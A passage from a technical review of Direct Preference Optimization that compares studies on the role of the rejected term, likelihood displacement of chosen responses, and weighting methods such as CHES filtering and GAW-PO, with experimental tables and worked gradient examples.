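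In a simpler experiment, DPO pushed the number of headings far beyond the number in the chosen responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

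This is probably because the two responses in such a pair share most of their features, so their gradients largely cancel and what remains points towards more headings. With the chosen term alone, nothing cancels the pull towards three headings, which is fewer than this model already writes. The result is strong evidence that the contrast between the terms can teach something that neither response demonstrates. The 81 headings are also a warning that this contrast can push a model further than anyone wants. Because Geng and colleagues didn't train on the rejected responses alone, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase required the chosen term.

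They then applied the idea to a full training recipe. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model that Tülu 3's preference training starts from, averages 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They trained it with DPO on pairs of responses from two small models from a single family, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu after DPO |
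|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, mostly from much stronger models | n/a | 63.0 |

Some of the gains may come from ordinary imitation that the average scores don't show. Qwen 2.5 3B is no better than Tülu overall, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu could have learned mathematics directly from its responses. Other gains are harder to explain by imitation. Training on the Llama pairs raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the Llama model that wrote the chosen responses scores only 75.7. With the Qwen 3B pairs, Tülu reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, about twice Qwen's 17.8.

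Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a model of yes-or-no classification. A student and two teachers are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a smaller angle to the true direction means higher accuracy. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's label, with a flat weight. When the teachers agree, the two gradients cancel. The average update is then proportional to

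direction of the better teacher − direction of the worse teacher.

This difference points partly towards the truth whenever one teacher is more accurate than the other, even if both are worse than the student. The teachers' errors add noise, but in many dimensions that noise is nearly perpendicular to the student's errors and does little harm at first. In more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

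However, the improvement in this example is tiny. If the errors of all three are exactly perpendicular to one another, the student peaks at about 80.2%. With endless training, its direction approaches the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below both teachers' accuracy. The theory explains why contrast between weak responses can point in the right direction, but not why the gains in real models are so large. It gives another reason not to train indefinitely with a flat weight.

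### Varying the quality of each response

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025; not the group behind Pre-DPO) seem to reach the opposite conclusion with the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO with different combinations of them. The prompts came from Open Assistant 2 (4,603) and UltraFeedback (41,633). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

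| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 1.7 points on Open Assistant 2 and 2.9 on UltraFeedback, while changing the chosen response moved it by 5.7 and 10.7 points, respectively. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses.

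Lowering the quality of the chosen response while keeping the worst one as rejected also narrows the gap between them, so this experiment changes two things at once. Further runs vary them separately. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate by 0.8. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap at constant chosen quality, but the rewards of the chosen responses in those comparisons differ by 0.6 to 1.4, so the gains of 1.4 and 0.8 points are more reliable.

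All of these runs kept the rejected term, so they test only the data. Pan and colleagues also ran supervised training on the best responses alone, and comparing that run with DPO on the same chosen responses tests the term itself. They used benchmarks including IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and TruthfulQA, which measures whether it avoids common falsehoods. The results on UltraFeedback were as follows.

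| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Chosen-only, best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Chosen-only training gave almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and most of the gain on GSM8K. DPO with the worst responses as rejected did better on the other three benchmarks, by 3.2 to 5.1 points. The rejected term therefore helped here, though its benefit barely showed on AlpacaEval 2.

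Pan and colleagues trained the chosen-only model to check a theorem about a form of DPO that keeps the chosen responses fixed but has the current model generate a new rejected response at every step. The gradient of log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples because probabilities must sum to one. When β is small and all weights are near one half, the rejected terms therefore cancel on average. The slight variation in the weights leaves only a weak pull towards the reference model, so the method reduces to supervised training plus a KL penalty. This form of DPO scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on Open Assistant 2 and 37.6 when trained on UltraFeedback. Chosen-only training scored 18.7 and 35.8.

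The theorem gives a case where the rejected term contributes little, but it relies on fresh, unfiltered samples. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset whose rejected responses differ systematically from what the model writes now.

### Can DPO surpass its chosen responses?

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO can't be expected to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. They derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when a prompt's chosen and rejected responses come from independent distributions:

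π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y)]^(1/β),

where p_chosen and p_rejected are the probabilities of response y in those two distributions. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, everything cancels except p_chosen, so DPO would simply reproduce the chosen responses.

But with a smaller β or other rejected responses, the same formula lets the model go further. Suppose responses are either good or bad. The starting model writes good ones 80% of the time, 60% of the chosen responses are good, and 40% of the rejected ones are good. Supervised training on the chosen responses would pull the model down towards 60%. DPO multiplies the odds of a good response by 2.25^(1/β). At β = 1, the odds rise from 4 to 9, which means 90% good responses. At β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of over 3,000. Real training stops far short of this optimum and no model fits the data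 perfectly, but the example matches what Geng and colleagues observed. The chosen and rejected distributions enter the formula with equal and opposite exponents, so it doesn't make chosen quality dominant.

Studies still disagree about how much the quality of the chosen response matters. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of different sizes. Tülu's average score rose as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. It also stopped improving much once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as Tülu. Pan and colleagues, however, saw steady gains from better chosen responses. Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues saw their largest gains on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge may reward a style that the best responses demonstrate, while Geng and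 colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks.

They also ranked several responses to each prompt with a reward model, whereas Geng and colleagues changed which model wrote the responses. Switching to a model that writes better responses on average is a less precise way to raise quality than picking the best response to each prompt. The two results can both hold for their own data, and neither shows what happens when the rejected term is removed.

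### Keeping the chosen responses and replacing the rejected ones

Coding experiments by Cai and colleagues provide the most direct test of both removing the rejected term and changing the rejected response. They first trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to imitate correct GPT-4o solutions. From there, every run at a given size used the same 24,248 prompts, with the same chosen solutions and training settings. One run trained on the chosen solutions alone, and the others used DPO with different rejected responses.

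The rejected responses were failed solutions, some written by the model itself after the imitation stage and others by a smaller model. As controls, Cai and colleagues used meaningless text of the same length, and code from a smaller model that they moved to the wrong prompt and shuffled word by word. The scores are the percentage of sampled solutions that passed all tests, with four samples for each of 5,000 new problems. The last column shows the best of the smaller Qwen models.

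| Model size | Before | Chosen-only | DPO: own failures | DPO: gibberish | DPO: shuffled code | DPO: smaller model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 67.5 |

The rejected term could help or hurt, depending on where the rejected responses came from. When they were the model's own failures, DPO did worse than chosen-only training at the three smaller sizes, by 1.4 to 3.6 points. When they were failures from a smaller model, DPO did better at every size, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Picking the best source after the fact inflates these gains slightly, but all 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen model beat chosen-only training. The advantage was less consistent on four outside coding benchmarks, where several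 of these combinations scored below chosen-only training.

Training a model on its own failures hurts mainly when the model samples its answers. With greedy decoding, the 14B and 72B models trained on their own failures beat the chosen-only models by 0.8 and 1.5 points. They also solved slightly more problems at least once in four attempts. This training seems to have made the models' answers less consistent without making the models less able to find a solution.

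The squeezing effect can't account for the whole gain from using smaller models' failures as rejected responses. Their text tends to be unlikely under the trained model, so squeezing could make sampled answers more reliable without any new skill. But the best smaller-model runs also beat chosen-only training by 0.9 to 1.8 points with greedy decoding, which involves no sampling.

Using gibberish as the rejected response gave almost the same result as chosen-only training, except at 7B. These runs are also the closest available approximation to chosen-only training with DPO's weight, since lowering the probability of random text should teach the model little about code. The approximation is rough because the model quickly learns to avoid gibberish, and the weight then shrinks on the chosen term too.

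More surprisingly, shuffled code beat gibberish at every size, even though it had no valid syntax and came from another problem. It recovered 40% to 93% of the advantage over gibberish that unshuffled code on the wrong prompts had. Part of the rejected term's value therefore does not come from specific mistakes. DPO may be training the model to move away from the vocabulary and habits of weaker models in general.

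Cai and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both DPO and chosen-only supervised training, a tenth of the rate in the imitation stage. Matching the settings is sensible for an ablation, but the chosen-only training might have done better at a higher rate.

### Quality or likelihood?

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected response matters little, but changing the rejected responses in the coding experiments changed the score by up to 5.8 points. The two sets of experiments probably differ because they varied different properties. Reward-model scores measure how good a response is, but Cai and colleagues found that a higher likelihood of the rejected response under the reference model predicted a lower final score. The correlation across sources ranged from −0.75 for the 32B model to −0.97 for the 7B model.

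These correlations cover only five to eight sources each, and model size varies along with likelihood. To separate the two, Cai and colleagues generated eight candidates per prompt from one source, then used either likely or unlikely ones as the rejected responses for the 14B model. They kept only prompts where the selected responses passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. Unlikely responses gave better results for every source, by at most 1.2 percentage points (63.1% against 61.9%). Test results are a crude measure of quality, but this experiment shows that rejected responses of similar quality can have different effects.

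One reason may be that a near miss shares many features with a correct answer, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of things the model should keep. That would fit a result from Geng and colleagues, who trained Tülu to prefer responses from Qwen 72B over those from Qwen 32B or 14B. Tülu performed worse after this training than before it. Both responses were much better than what Tülu could write, and the probability of both fell during training.

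The model's own failures hurt here, although the theorem from Pan and colleagues predicts a tie with chosen-only training. The difference arises because the failures were fixed before training and filtered to include only wrong answers. The gradients of fixed samples stop averaging to zero as soon as the model changes, and filtering prevents them from averaging to zero even at the start.

### Turning rejected responses into supervised data

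A model can also learn from the information in a rejected response without a rejected term in the loss. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In the paper's method, nSFT, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a correct description and writes new questions about the errors. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, the new questions would ask whether the image shows a travel book and whether it shows a recipe book. The model then trains on these questions and their correct answers with an ordinary supervised loss.

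The table shows the total change across eight benchmarks after training with 10,000 examples from each dataset. The study also reports a ninth benchmark, MME, but excludes it from the totals. In the DPO column, the chosen response is the correct answer and the rejected response is the model's own answer.

| Dataset | Chosen-only | DPO | nSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRVQA | +1.1 | +2.3 | +14.4 |
| TextCaps | +1.0 | +7.9 | +16.2 |
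| LLaVA-150k | +3.7 | +4.8 | +18.7 |

Two other versions of DPO, which construct their pairs differently, gained between 8.3 and 13.4, less than nSFT. Comparing the chosen-only and DPO columns tests the rejected term, and DPO does better on all three datasets, though only slightly on two.

The success of nSFT is weaker evidence about the rejected term. GPT-4 passes on the rejected response with added corrections, guided by a long list of possible visual errors. In an ablation on four benchmarks, most of the gain disappeared without that list. Removing the original chosen answers made little difference, presumably because GPT-4 had already used them to write the new questions. So nSFT is a useful option, but because it replaces the rejected term with better supervised data, it doesn't show the effect of deleting the term alone.

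Zhu and colleagues also attribute the weakness of chosen-only training to the missing rejected response, but one of their ablations suggests a second cause. Chosen-only training scored 3.6 points below DPO in total across three benchmarks, and adding a KL penalty raised its total by 2.2 points. More than half of DPO's apparent benefit could therefore have come from staying close to the reference model. This is a single small experiment, and its DPO version used different pairs, but the same confound affects every comparison between plain supervised training and DPO.

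### When the rejected term is worth having

The results of removing the rejected term while keeping the chosen responses fixed conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. The table shows changes from the starting model. Scales differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Comparison | What the chosen responses offer the model | Chosen-only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Worse than its own | −7.8 | +0.6 |
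| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, 14B | More of what it has already imitated | +0.7 | −2.0 to +2.4 |
| Pan and colleagues, UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 | The best of several responses | +23.1 | +20.9 to +23.8 |

Imitation alone can provide most of the improvement when the chosen responses are much better than the model's own. If they offer little or nothing new, any gain has to come from the contrast with the rejected responses, so the rejected term is essential. The third row shows that the rejected term can also do harm if the rejected responses are badly suited to the model.

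In all four rows, chosen-only training also lacks DPO's weight and reference model. That probably doesn't explain the result in the first row, where imitation pulls the model towards worse responses whatever the weight, but it could easily explain differences of a point or two in the other rows.

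## When the chosen response loses probability: how the two terms interact

The chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO training, even though one of the two gradient terms raises its probability, because each term affects the probabilities of both responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss.

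The chosen response's probability can fall sharply. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a run with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF dialogues in which chosen responses lost 11.9 nats of log-probability on average and rejected ones lost 26.4. The gap between them widened by 14.5 nats, as minimizing the DPO loss is meant to do, but a typical chosen response became almost 150,000 times less likely.

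The chosen term therefore raises the probability of the chosen response when it acts alone, but the two terms together may not. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

### How one update moves both responses

Write a for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and b for that of the rejected one. A plain gradient step on one pair changes the parameters by C · (a − b), where C is the learning rate times β times the weight. If the step is small, the log-probability of any response changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with this step. (The inner product of two vectors is large when both are long and point the same way.) This gives

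change in log π(chosen) ≈ C · (|a|² − a·b)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C · (a·b − |b|²).

In both lines, the first part comes from the chosen term and the second from the rejected term. The chosen term adds |a|² to the chosen response, which is never negative. The rejected term subtracts a·b, so the chosen response falls when

a·b > |a|².

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap changes by C · |a − b|², which can't be negative. A small step on a pair therefore never narrows that pair's gap. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the following three ways the gap can widen.

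| Inner product a·b | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above \|a\|², below \|b\|² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above \|b\|², below \|a\|² | Rises further | Rises |

A pair's own update can lower the probability of its chosen response only if the rejected gradient b is longer than the chosen gradient a, because a·b can't exceed |a| · |b|. The cosine of the angle between the gradients must also exceed |a|/|b|. In the summarization runs that Yuan and colleagues plot, this cosine is roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At 0.85, the chosen response loses probability once the rejected gradient is about 18% longer than the chosen one.

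The weight is part of C, so it can't change which of these cases applies to a pair. Chen and colleagues derive a continuous-time version of these equations for losses that weight the two terms differently. Unlike DPO, such a loss can give the chosen term more weight to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. They add that the condition applies to a single moment in training and doesn't predict how a whole run will go.

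### An example with three responses

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and gives three responses logits of θ, 2θ and −3θ. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely, and the gradients of their log-probabilities are 1, 2 and −3. The first is the chosen response and the second is the rejected one. With C = 1, the chosen term raises θ by 1 and the rejected term lowers it by 2.

| First-order change in log-probability | Chosen | Rejected | Other |
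|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen term alone | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| Rejected term alone | −2 | −4 | +6 |
| Both terms | −1 | −2 | +3 |

Here a·b is 2 and |a|² is 1, so the chosen response loses probability. The third response, which is not in the training pair, gains all the probability the other two lose. The chosen term alone would narrow the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, because it raises the rejected response more than the chosen one. Swapping the two labels reverses the step, so both responses gain probability and the third loses it.

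The effects of the two terms add up for one small step, but not over a whole run, because the gradients and the weight change along the way. By the time DPO has lowered θ to −1, the gap between the two log-ratios is only 1 nat, but the third response has 97.6% of the probability, the chosen response 1.8%, and the rejected response 0.7%. The gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have grown to 3.9 and 4.9, so the next step of the same size lowers the chosen log-probability almost four times as much as the first one did. At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.475, so it has barely slowed the updates.

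Training on the chosen term alone would instead raise θ only to about 0.28, with the chosen response at 38% and the rejected one at 50%. Training on the rejected term alone would lower θ indefinitely. Adding the results of these two runs doesn't give DPO's result, so comparing a chosen-only run with a rejected-only run can't show how much of DPO's effect comes from each term.

### The role of shared words

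Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on TL;DR and tracked the log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected summaries, which rose and fell almost together. Overall, both fell for Llama 3 and rose for Mistral during the run. A joint rise can also be harmful if the rejected responses are things a model should never write.

They then looked for the cause with a simpler task, in which GPT-2 had to name the sentiment of a tweet. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected response the wrong one. In one dataset, each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". In others, the same words followed the label in both responses, such as "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement".

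The chosen response gained probability only in the single-word dataset; it lost some with the short ending and more with the long one. The cosine between the two gradients was negative for most of the single-word run, positive with the short ending, and higher with the long one. This is because the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were often nearly parallel.

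Suppose GPT-2 gives a word in the ending a probability of 0.9 after the right label and 0.8 after the wrong one. The chosen term pushes the word's logit up with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected term pushes it down with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the two contexts share parameters, the downward push outweighs the upward one, and the word becomes less likely after both labels. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this result for responses that differ in one word, assuming the model gives the ending a higher probability after the right label. Words before the label have the same context in both responses, so the two pushes on them cancel.

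The experiment is good evidence that shared words link the two responses' probabilities, but it doesn't confirm that the inner-product condition predicts displacement in practice. With each ending, the measured inner product stayed below the threshold, yet the chosen response's probability still fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. The condition also covers only the effect of a pair's own update. Every pair in these datasets has the same ending, so updates from other pairs could also lower the chosen response's probability. An adaptive optimizer would shift the threshold too.

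### Displacement with one-word responses

Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found severe displacement even when each response was a single token. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

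| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

Other spellings of the chosen word also gained in the first three rows, but training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" still made it more likely to say "Yes". The change in the last row is less harmful. Razin and colleagues saw similar results both when they skipped the initial fine-tuning and when they replaced DPO's loss with IPO's squared loss. The IPO result makes sense because IPO changes only the weight.

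Their explanation starts from the last layer of a language model, which multiplies a hidden vector (the model's internal summary of the text so far) by a fixed-length vector for each token. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction

vector of the chosen token − vector of the rejected token,

and the tokens whose own vectors align best with this difference gain the most. The vectors for "No" and "Never" probably have much in common. Subtracting one from the other removes the common part, and what remains may point towards "Yes". The three-response example is a miniature version, with the numbers 1, 2 and −3 as the token vectors and θ as the hidden vector.

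This seems to contradict a theorem from Yuan and colleagues, in which DPO always raises the probability of a one-token chosen response. The theorem assumes that only the last layer learns and the hidden vectors stay fixed, which rules out the mechanism that Razin and colleagues describe. Their experiments also started differently. Under the theorem's assumptions, the upward push is proportional to (1 − the chosen token's probability) + the rejected token's probability. When the chosen token starts at 0.99, that push is small, and movement of the hidden vector can easily outweigh it.

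### Which pairs cause it?

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let H be the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of a response. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

H(chosen) · H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|².

This has the same form as the inner-product condition, a·b − |a|², with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training.

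"Unintentional Unalignment" ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. For all three models tested, the higher a set's score, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring set, it rose. Neither edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, nor the similarity of the final hidden vectors predicted the fall.

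CHES partly measures length. Razin and colleagues note that high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response, because hidden vectors in current models nearly always point partly in the same direction. If all hidden vectors were identical, the score would be positive exactly when the rejected response was longer. Comparing CHES with the difference in length alone would show how much the hidden vectors add.

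### When safety training reduces refusals

The most serious example of displacement comes from an attempt to train models to refuse harmful requests. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each generate two responses to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset, and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses or neither was a refusal. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

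Refusals on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on new prompts. Both models already refused most requests before DPO, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", when DPO lowered the probability of one refusal, the probability of the other also fell, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

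Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES, adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses, and training on human-labeled responses from a range of other models. All three prevented the drop, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised loss did. Filtering worked as long as they kept no more than about 15% of the pairs.

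The comparison doesn't include a run trained on a random 5% of the pairs, so part of the benefit could come from training on less data. But less training alone wouldn't push refusals above their starting rate. A bigger problem is that the filter also tends to remove pairs in which both responses comply with the request. The chosen response in such a pair is harmful, so learning from it could reduce refusals even without displacement. But when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two refusals, refusals still dropped as they had on the full dataset, which is hard to explain without displacement.

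Discarding most of a dataset is wasteful, and other studies try to use the difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) moves them into supervised training and reports better results on UltraFeedback than with Cal-DPO or an added supervised loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs can be informative even if a margin-based loss handles them badly.

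Displacement isn't always a problem. Razin and colleagues suggest that it is usually benign in general instruction following, because DPO often improves performance there. If the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes, as in some experiments by Geng and colleagues, their probability should fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to a failure to account for responses outside the training pairs, and proposes a penalty that conserves the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses.

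### The 3D-properties experiments

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that displacement is part of a broader failure in DPO. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset.

Yan and colleagues' toy model is a small network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Each prompt has one correct response, and two of the ten responses never appear in the training pairs. The other eight each start at a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the correct responses first gain probability and then lose it, while the two unseen responses gain. If the correct and rejected responses both start at 0.12, the correct one peaks at about 0.6 and little probability moves to the unseen ones. Yan and colleagues use a starting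 probability of 0.12 to imitate pairs that a model wrote itself, and 0.02 to imitate text from elsewhere.

The toy run shows that the probability of the chosen response can change direction during training, so checking a condition only at the start is not enough. *ACPO* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model for images and text, where the chosen implicit reward rose at first and then declined markedly after step 1,000. But the toy model is trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas developers often train for only one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model exaggerates the effect.

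They also trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The chosen solutions came from the 33B model or the dataset, and the rejected ones from the 33B model or an older Qwen model. In the table, the changes are in nats per token on the training pairs, and the score is the percentage of MATH test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before DPO, the two models scored 6.0 and 25.7.

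| Chosen / rejected source | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 13B: score | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected | 33B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9 | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9 |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8 | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3 | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2 |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2 | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6 |

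The chosen responses lost probability only in the first row, which has the best score for both models, so a fall in the chosen log-probability is a poor guide to how well training went. That fall was small, especially for the 33B model, where it was about 1 nat over a 400-token solution. The chosen responses gained probability in the other six runs, although *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to drive both the chosen and rejected probabilities to zero.

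Yan and colleagues attribute the first row's success to the slow decline in the likelihood of its rejected responses. The 33B scores do get worse as this decline gets faster, but among the other three 13B runs, scores improve as it gets faster. The first row's success may instead come from better training data, since GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight solutions for its pairs.

### Does the rejected term dominate?

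Many papers explain displacement by saying that DPO's gradient is much larger for the rejected response than for the chosen one. An early source is Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, a theoretical paper without experiments. They write x₁ for the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ for the same ratio for the rejected response. Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each gives

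|∂loss/∂x₁| / |∂loss/∂x₂| = x₂ / x₁.

As training widens the gap, x₂/x₁ shrinks towards zero. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat the ratio in *SGDPO* and build a training method on it. Yan and colleagues derive a similar ratio from plain probabilities.

The conclusion about training doesn't follow from the algebra, although the algebra is correct. In the earlier example, the log-ratios are +2 and −3, β is 0.1, and the weight is 0.378. This makes x₁ 7.39 and x₂ 0.0498, and the two ways of measuring give very different results.

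| Derivative of the loss, ignoring sign | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to the probability ratio | 0.0051 | 0.76 |
| With respect to the log-probability | 0.0378 | 0.0378 |

By the first measure, the rejected response matters 148 times as much, and by the second they matter equally. The first asks how the loss would change if someone could move each probability ratio by the same absolute amount. Since x₂ is only 0.0498, lowering it by 0.01 is a large relative change, while the same change to x₁ is trivial. Training doesn't adjust these ratios directly, however. It adjusts parameters, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the gradient of its ratio, which is

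∇x₂ = x₂ · ∇ log π(rejected).

The factor x₂ shrinks as fast as the derivative grows. Their product is 0.76 × 0.0498 = 0.0378, the same coefficient as for the chosen response.

The same cancellation occurs in the rejected gradient, which Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) write as ∇π/π in *InfoPO*. As π shrinks, so does ∇π, and their quotient is ∇ log π. For a single token, the length of this gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds √2. This undermines their argument that the rejected gradient becomes extremely large as π approaches zero. Yan and colleagues concede in an appendix that the token-level gradients of the two responses have the same scale.

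They also contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients they find balanced. But they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to the rewards and DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities. DPO's loss has the same form as the reward model's, so its derivatives with respect to the two implicit rewards are also equal and opposite.

Terms with equal coefficients can still have unequal effects, because the gradients they multiply can differ in length. In the three-response example, x₁ and x₂ both start at 1, so Feng and colleagues' ratio is 1 and the log-probability coefficients are also equal, but the rejected term moves the parameter twice as far as the chosen term.

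The rejected term can therefore dominate an update, but only for a reason that neither measure captures. A plausible one is that unlikely tokens have longer gradients. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the length of the gradient with respect to the logits is √2 · (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. It grows from 0.14 at p = 0.9 to 1.27 at p = 0.1, and approaches 1.41 as p nears 0. So the rejected gradient may well lengthen as training makes the response less likely, but by a limited amount and not in proportion to 1/π. Yuan and colleagues usually found that the rejected gradient was longer than the chosen one, which is necessary for a pair's own update to lower the probability of its chosen response.

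## Shrinking the rejected term instead of removing it

If the rejected term lowers the probability of the chosen response, weakening the term may work better than removing it. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may contain several correct steps, and ordinary DPO penalises them along with the mistake. With GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues try to identify the tokens in those correct steps before training and reduce the penalty on each.

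### How GAW-PO sets its factors

For each rejected token, GAW-PO computes the gradient of its log-probability and takes the inner product with two other gradients. One comes from the chosen response in the same pair, and the other is the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. A large positive inner product means that penalising the token would undo some of what the model learns from chosen responses. The method keeps the larger inner product as the token's score, s, and multiplies the token's log-ratio by

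factor = σ(−s / largest |s| in that response).

The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so the factors are between 0.27 and 0.73, and every rejected token loses at least 27% of its penalty. This contradicts Dutulescu and colleagues' statement that tokens in conflict with the chosen responses keep factors close to 1. The average factor is 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the rejected term as well as redistributing it.

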